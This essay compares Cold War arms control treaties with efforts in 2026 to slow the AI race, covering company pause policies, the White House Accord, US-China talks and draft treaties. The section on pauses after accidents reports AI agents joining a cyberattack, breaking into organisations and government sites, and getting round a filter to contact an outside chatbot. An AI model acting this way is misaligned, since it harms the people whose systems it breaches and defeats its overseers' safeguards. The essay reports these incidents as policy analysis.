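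The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to ban MIRVs in 1970, when the United States had them ready and the Soviet Union had not begun testing. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin thought the United States demanded on-site inspection because it knew the Soviet Union would refuse. The demand also had a technical basis. Potter (1977) reports the common assumption that confirming the removal of MIRVs required holding a radiation detector close to the missile.

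Henry Kissinger, who led the American side, gave other reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up, and that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. In 1974 he told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully, although Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that he and the other negotiators knew warhead numbers would rise sharply. The American lead was short, and *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviets would build their own MIRVs, which gave the Soviets a chance to overtake the United States.

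In November 1974, the leaders agreed on a high cap. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). This framework became the basis of SALT II. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty.

### Destroying a whole class of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to NATO (2019). Although the Soviet Union gave up more missiles, the treaty removed American ones in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. It also removed the Soviet SS-20s that threatened Western Europe.

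Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors inventoried the other side's missiles and then watched the other side burn them, blow them up or cut them in half. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* adds that each side could also monitor certain factories and make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first. The total ban made inspectors' work easier because finding a single missile would prove a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 it would reveal almost nothing.

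The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The treaty later collapsed over Russia's 9M729 missile, whose tests each looked legal on their own. American intelligence concluded that Russia had fired it beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it did but denied its range, and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile defence launchers and drones.

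US officials took the matter to Congress in 2011 and to Russia in 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Detection was reasonably quick, so most of the delay came from arguing about the evidence and deciding how to respond. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty barred it from building missiles that neighbours such as China could build, and President Trump also cited China's missiles when he announced the withdrawal. When the treaty ended after 31 years, it bound only some of the states that mattered.

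### New START and the months since

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. Under New START, signed in 2010, the two sides counted the warheads actually on missiles. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how, on some visits, inspectors picked a missile at short notice and counted its warheads under covers that hid their design, so they learned little beyond the number they needed. The count was weakest for bombers, because each counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. A country with 60 bombers could therefore have had about 1,000 more warheads than its official total, though neither side usually kept its bombers loaded.

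New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped exchanging data, but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports the State Department's January 2025 judgment that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 but had committed no large-scale violation.

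New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding cap for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied. Russia then promised to stay within them as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials want a new treaty that covers China as well as Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out.

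China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Pentagon estimates, according to the NTI, that China has just over 600 warheads, almost three times the 2020 figure, and will likely have 1,000 by 2030. The Soviet Union took the same position in 1964, as did Japan in 1934. A freeze preserves the existing ranking, so a country that is catching up has little reason to accept one. A third party also makes an agreement harder to sustain, as Barrett's model predicts.

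Talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September 2026, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). Xi's statement omitted China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, which *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) identifies as one possible opening. That morning, Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up.

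### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. They also gain some assurance that their neighbours won't build a bomb.

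The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that no member diverts nuclear material from its power stations and laboratories. A bomb takes roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, and a state with separated plutonium could build one within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a loss of that size within a month. It allows three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, which takes longer to prepare.

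At first the inspectors visited only sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 war, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, some of it next door to buildings they had been inspecting. A 1997 protocol gives them wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel doesn't admit it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors' analysis showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The detection worked, but a military response could have started a war that destroyed Seoul. Other countries instead agreed to supply North Korea with fuel and reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in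 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Comparison with Kennedy's numbers may overstate the treaty's effect, because he was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed. Many members never wanted a bomb, and alliances stopped some that did. Taiwan belonged to the treaty but worked secretly on plutonium until 1988, when an official defected and the United States, its protector, made it shut the reactor. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and then joined the treaty.

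### What parties can count, and where the race goes next

Negotiators did best with objects that are big, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else, such as battleships and missile silos. Inspectors can also keep accounts of plutonium, which is neither big nor purely military, because it is rare and only a few kinds of plant produce it. Germs, by contrast, can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. The ban on biological weapons set the limit at zero, as the INF Treaty did for the missiles it covered, but finding a fermenter does not prove a violation as finding a banned missile would.

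When a treaty limits some weapons, rivals put their effort into those it leaves out. They built cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and MIRVs after SALT I in 1972, and the INF Treaty still allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Whether this defeats the treaty's purpose depends on the substitute. Cruisers cost much less than battleships and could not win a war between fleets, so the naval powers were still better off. MIRVs increased the danger from the weapons whose numbers SALT I had frozen.

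A negotiator could respond by limiting everything at once, but a wider treaty takes longer to negotiate and needs more intrusive checks. The naval powers took eight years to close the cruiser gap, and the superpowers did not require real cuts in warheads until START I. In both cases the parties could tolerate the delay. The leading country also tends to defend a gap in the treaty, since it is usually ahead in the newest weapon. The United States did this with MIRVs and faced Soviet MIRVs within about five years.

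### Would they have done it anyway?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. Much of the record fits this. Nixon gave up germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and SALT I barred the United States from building launchers of a kind it had stopped building five years earlier. Briefing notes from May 1972, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), promote the agreement as interrupting Soviet programmes without affecting American ones, if the online transcription is genuine. The INF Treaty became possible only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race. In 1991 he and President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without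 any treaty.

Other evidence counts against the objection. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which was about three quarters complete, because the treaty forbade finishing it. Congress might have cancelled some ships anyway to save money, but governments rarely sink a ship they have mostly paid for. The Soviet Union was adding some 200 land-based missiles a year before SALT I, and at that rate it would have added another 1,000 by the time the agreement expired. It may have already built most of the missiles it planned to, although the American negotiators did not think so.

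When countries' forces are at or near a limit, that also suggests the limit matters. Russia's warhead count was close to the New START cap in 2024, and navies that had mostly built smaller cruisers went straight to the 10,000-ton limit. But a limit can also become a target, as it did with the cruisers.

The best way to test whether a treaty restrains states is to see what they do when its limits lapse. Japan began the *Yamato* as soon as it could, so the naval treaty had been restraining it. The evidence since New START expired is weaker so far. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calculates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side fully loaded its missiles and bombers, and says both had planned their forces assuming the limits would hold. Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* calls for about 2,400 deployed American warheads.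 A month after the expiry, the US Air Force tested a land-based missile with two re-entry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*, but one test doesn't show that a build-up has begun. If neither side adds many warheads over the next few years, the objection will look stronger.

The objection also assumes that each state's intentions are fixed. In a stag hunt, a state intends to hold back if its rival does, and a treaty with good verification can determine whether it does. The withdrawals of 1991 were made without such a treaty, so nobody could verify them, and the short-range weapons Russia kept are now an American argument against renewing the old limits. But the treaty banning biological weapons made no difference to the Soviet Union, which was determined to cheat.

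### How far missiles resemble models

Supervised destruction, the strongest feature of the INF Treaty, does little to control finished AI models. A missile cut in half can't be used again, but a developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy on a pocket-sized drive. Theft can also give a model to a country that could never have trained it. The computer chips used to train models are more like plutonium, because they are scarce physical objects made in few factories.

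But a cap on chips has the same gap that SALT I had. If better methods doubled what each chip could do every year, a country with a frozen stock could do eight times as much with it after three years. The added capability would be as hard to see from outside as the warheads in the nose of a missile. Developers might also shift effort from training models to running them longer on each problem, which a limit on training would not cover.

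AI has civilian uses, which makes it more like biology or nuclear power than like battleships. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let members keep civilian reactors if they accepted inspections. This was possible because fuel for a power station needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb. A model that helps chemists design medicines may be able to help someone design a poison without any modification.

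Governments owned the missiles and could order them scrapped, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and most of the data centres. There is precedent for inspecting private property, since Soviet inspectors spent years outside a privately run missile plant in Utah. Companies can also fight limits. Three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement at the failed naval conference of 1927. The arrangement became public only when he sued them for more money. AI companies are far richer than those shipbuilders were, though some say they want limits.

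## Attempts to slow the AI race

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, started his own AI company that year.

By 2026 some AI companies were themselves appealing for the race to slow, and governments had begun to reach agreements about AI. The history of treaties suggests five questions about each attempt: whether it limits the speed of development, whom it binds, what is verified, what a violator loses, and who compensates a party that gives something up.

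### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped this promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One argument for the change is that a company holding back alone loses customers and, in Gan's model, achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

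But if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would pause, because only one can have a significant lead. If the top two were level, neither would pause, however dangerous their work was. In Armstrong's model, teams that know each other's capabilities take the least care when the race is close. A promise to pause if the other leading companies also paused would work better in a close race, because companies that were level could all keep it.

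### Amodei's three steps

Employees in the industry took up the subject in July 2026 with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter bound nobody, because employees can't set their company's speed. Two months later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

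Altman pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. So the step that spread was admitting evaluators, which slows a company only slightly. Evaluators may find a dangerous model before its release, but admitting them doesn't oblige a company to delay training its next model.

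In his second essay, Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, wants to go further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are.

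### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 after their agents did things nobody had authorised. In July, according to METR, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

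OpenAI had to stop again in September, after an agent in training got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in further safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. By then, OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

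Each company paused alone, without asking its rivals to do the same. These pauses are consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, because a company's payoffs change when it discovers a fault in its own systems. In the first example of Anthropic and OpenAI, racing brought a company 4 in revenue, against a loss of 3 from added risk. If a known fault raises that loss to 5, racing leaves the company 1 worse off whatever its rival does, so it stops. Once it has fixed the fault, the loss falls back to 3 and racing leaves it 1 better off. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it ended the August hold.

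These pauses show that a company can interrupt its most important work within days, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would accept a slower pace for years because of a danger to everyone else.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

If the leading AI companies agreed to slow down together, they would risk violating the Sherman Act, the US law that forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to cut output as illegal without considering whether it did any good. Companies that lose such a case can owe private plaintiffs three times the damage they suffered, and executives can go to prison.

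An agreement to train models more slowly isn't quite an agreement to produce less, so a court might weigh its effects. Safety would still be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad in their trade, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

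The Justice Department has sued companies before for agreeing to slow a technology. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce exhaust fumes, and they settled without admitting it. That case concerned a protective technology, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that may be dangerous. But in both cases rivals agree not to outdo each other, and a judge would have to rely on the companies or an expert to say which technologies are dangerous.

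The law allows any AI company to slow down by itself. Companies may also jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development and then obey any limit it sets, and they may do safety research together. It is less clear whether a company may announce that it will slow down if its competitors do, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against firms merely for inviting rivals to collude.

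Informal approval from the White House wouldn't protect AI companies that agreed to slow down from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval by officials gives a cartel no immunity. The Defense Production Act offers a legal defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, and the government used it during the pandemic to let suppliers of medical goods coordinate. No one has tested whether it could cover an AI slowdown.

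Competition law also complicates the early disclosure that sustains a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator who passes one company's plans to another helps competitors exchange sensitive information, which is also how cartels enforce their agreements. A government agency could reduce this problem by collecting the information and publishing only whether each company was within the limit.

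### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Its safety promises had no deadlines until the companies met his AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it plans to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, all by the end of the year. The companies also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

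The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company also chooses its own auditor.

None of this limits speed, so Gan expects the audits to leave the race unchanged. Good controls might still have prevented the July break-ins. The auditors could also become useful later, since an agreement on pace would need people inside each company who know what it is training. But the membership would have to change, because all six signatories are American, and Nvidia sells chips to the other five and so earns more when they race.

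### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first US-China dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks in New York (Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). At the summit, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Nobody has made clear what counts as an incident or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

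Both governments were careful to promise little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China while the US was far ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

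An incident channel can still be useful. The Straits Times cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack if stray AI agents got into the other's infrastructure. A quick explanation could prevent a false alarm that ends an agreement or starts a war, but only if the other side believes it. A government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation.

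The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The article also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

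The understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither army has said it wants machines to start major operations on their own, so the understanding may be another promise to do what both would have done anyway. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

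The United States and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but by 4 December there was no prominent report of its results. Trump and Xi planned to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

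### Proposals that would limit speed

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would hold a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. The late start gives engineers years to develop verification methods that aren't ready yet, but it also lets both sides accumulate chips, which in Gan's model shortens the time left to respond to cheating. The pause would also come too late if somebody built an uncontrollable system before 2035, so something else would have to hold back the race until then.

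Researchers also published draft treaties in 2025 and 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the more detailed, proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times that many. People could keep using existing AI, while inspectors would track chips and check what ran on them.

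The draft also forbids research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify. This addresses the kind of gap that SALT I left by not restricting MIRVs. But inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can find out what researchers are thinking about. Violators would face measures as severe as sabotage or military attack on their hardware, so the treaty would have the same problems as deterrence by sabotage. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

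A leading state could instead try to make its lead less frightening to rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls trampling. This kind of restraint limits how a state uses AI but leaves it free to race. The aim is to remove a rival's reason to attack before the United States gets far enough ahead to trample it.

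Suppose that being trampled would be five times as bad for China as launching an attack that removes the danger. China then attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20 percent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and sees a 40 percent chance that the United States would use it for trampling, it attacks. To prevent this, the United States has to lower that 40 percent to 20. Now suppose China sees only an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if so. China then puts the chance of being trampled at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 26 percent, and the United States only has to lower the 40 percent to 31. Patell and Guest likewise conclude that reassurance is much easier when rivals are uncertain.

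The obvious first step is a public promise, since breaking it would damage a government's reputation. But Patell and Guest argue that a state with a decisive advantage might gain so much by breaking its promise that the damage wouldn't matter, and that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. They also note that intentions can change. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor may want different things. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that shape a model's behaviour. A rival would want to check that those rules were in place, which would be difficult given Trump's refusal to open up American AI.

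If reassurance worked, states would also have less reason to cut corners because they would have less to fear from coming second, like teams with low enmity in Armstrong's model. But the leading state might go faster once it no longer feared an attack.

| Attempt | Does it limit speed? | Whom does it bind? | What does anyone check? | What does a violator lose? | Who gets compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
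| Anthropic's February policy | Only if Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic | The company's own risk reports | Reputation | Nobody |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledges | Work inside the company | Reputation | Nobody |
| Amodei's industry coordination | Yes, if companies agree | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
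| Pauses after accidents | Yes, for a limited time | The company that pauses | Nothing that rivals can see | Nothing | Nobody |
| White House Accord | No | Six American companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | Nothing beyond reputation | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and channel | No | Two governments, which promise only to talk | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| Plan A | Yes, 2035–2040 | The countries that join | Compliance with the pause | The others' restraint, in Gan's model | Nobody, in Gan's model |
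| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Yes | Members, led by the United States and China | Chips, their use and research | Hardware, through sabotage or attack | No payment, but members keep existing AI |
| Patell and Guest's restraint | No | The United States | Depends on the method | Reputation, or the ability to trample | Rivals gain security |

So far, AI companies have limited their speed only voluntarily, and could drop those limits at any time. The lack of compensation for stopping matters less between evenly matched companies than between the United States and China, where one country is ahead and would give up more.

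### The case against slowing down

The most influential argument in Washington against slowing down is that China would take the lead. Trump said that people who want to slow down "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West doesn't.

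If China will race whatever the United States does, and coming second is intolerable, then the United States should race rather than slow down alone. But this is a weak argument against a verified agreement that slows both countries. Even without an agreement, a leader has some room to slow down. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead, the lowest figure Trump gave, and progress at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The American lead would last 24 months, during which the American companies would make 12 months of progress and gain 12 extra months for safety work. Bessent also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, which would lengthen the lead. But Chinese companies can copy American methods and catch up sooner, and a race is most dangerous when the two sides are level.

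Another objection is that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. Andreessen borrows an old comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers supported the ban because it raised their profits. *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which he wrote with his business partner Ben Horowitz, argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups. Fixed compliance costs can favour large companies, since a $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and all the revenue of one earning $10 million.

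The objection is strong against expensive rules that apply to everyone. A limit on only the largest training runs would spare most start-ups, and its effect on the leading companies would depend on its form. A ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, while a limit on the rate of progress would preserve the gap, which gives the leaders a commercial reason to prefer it. Amodei's preference for a speed limit therefore doesn't prove that he is sincere, though the proposal could still be good even if it is self-interested.

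Slowing AI development could also lead to deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen describes deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed as a form of murder. Roughly 60 million people die each year. On the extreme assumption that AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, which is small compared with the risks that many researchers fear. But if nobody learned anything about safety during the delay, the chance of extinction would stay the same, and no lives would be saved to offset the 60 million deaths.

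The economist Tyler Cowen would object to the arithmetic itself. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology this important, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press, and that keeping the world as it is was never an option. He has a point about confident forecasts, including forecasts of safety. But a risk we can't estimate may still be large, and uncertainty can also be a reason to go slower and keep options open.

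In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They would rather make society more resilient to AI's harms than restrict who can build it, since restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. The break-ins of 2026 partly fit their view, because they were security failures of a familiar kind. But the agents acted before their own developer noticed, which makes it harder to believe that people will have decades to adapt.

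The last objection, directed at both camps, is that talk of a race can bring one about. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk makes states insecure and discourages cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rivals can also see a race where there isn't one. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a Go program by Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. In a stag hunt, mistakenly believing that a rival is racing is enough to make a state race. But governments can't end a race just by talking about it differently once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to win, and people trying to stop the race by warning about it have to mention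 it.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts. More research could show whether extra time makes AI safer, and running an inspection scheme would show how much cheating it catches. China's intentions are harder to establish, but its response to an offer of a verified pause would reveal something about them. Companies' accounts could show who gains from a rule.

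Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. People differ on how much weight future generations deserve compared with patients who are dying now, on whether a few companies may expose everyone to a danger that most people never agreed to, and on how bad it would be for China to lead. Suppose that slowing down lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent but raises the chance of Chinese leadership from 20 to 40 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, slowing down reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 5 and adds a fifth of whatever loss one assigns to Chinese leadership. Someone would therefore favor slowing down only if they put that loss below 25.
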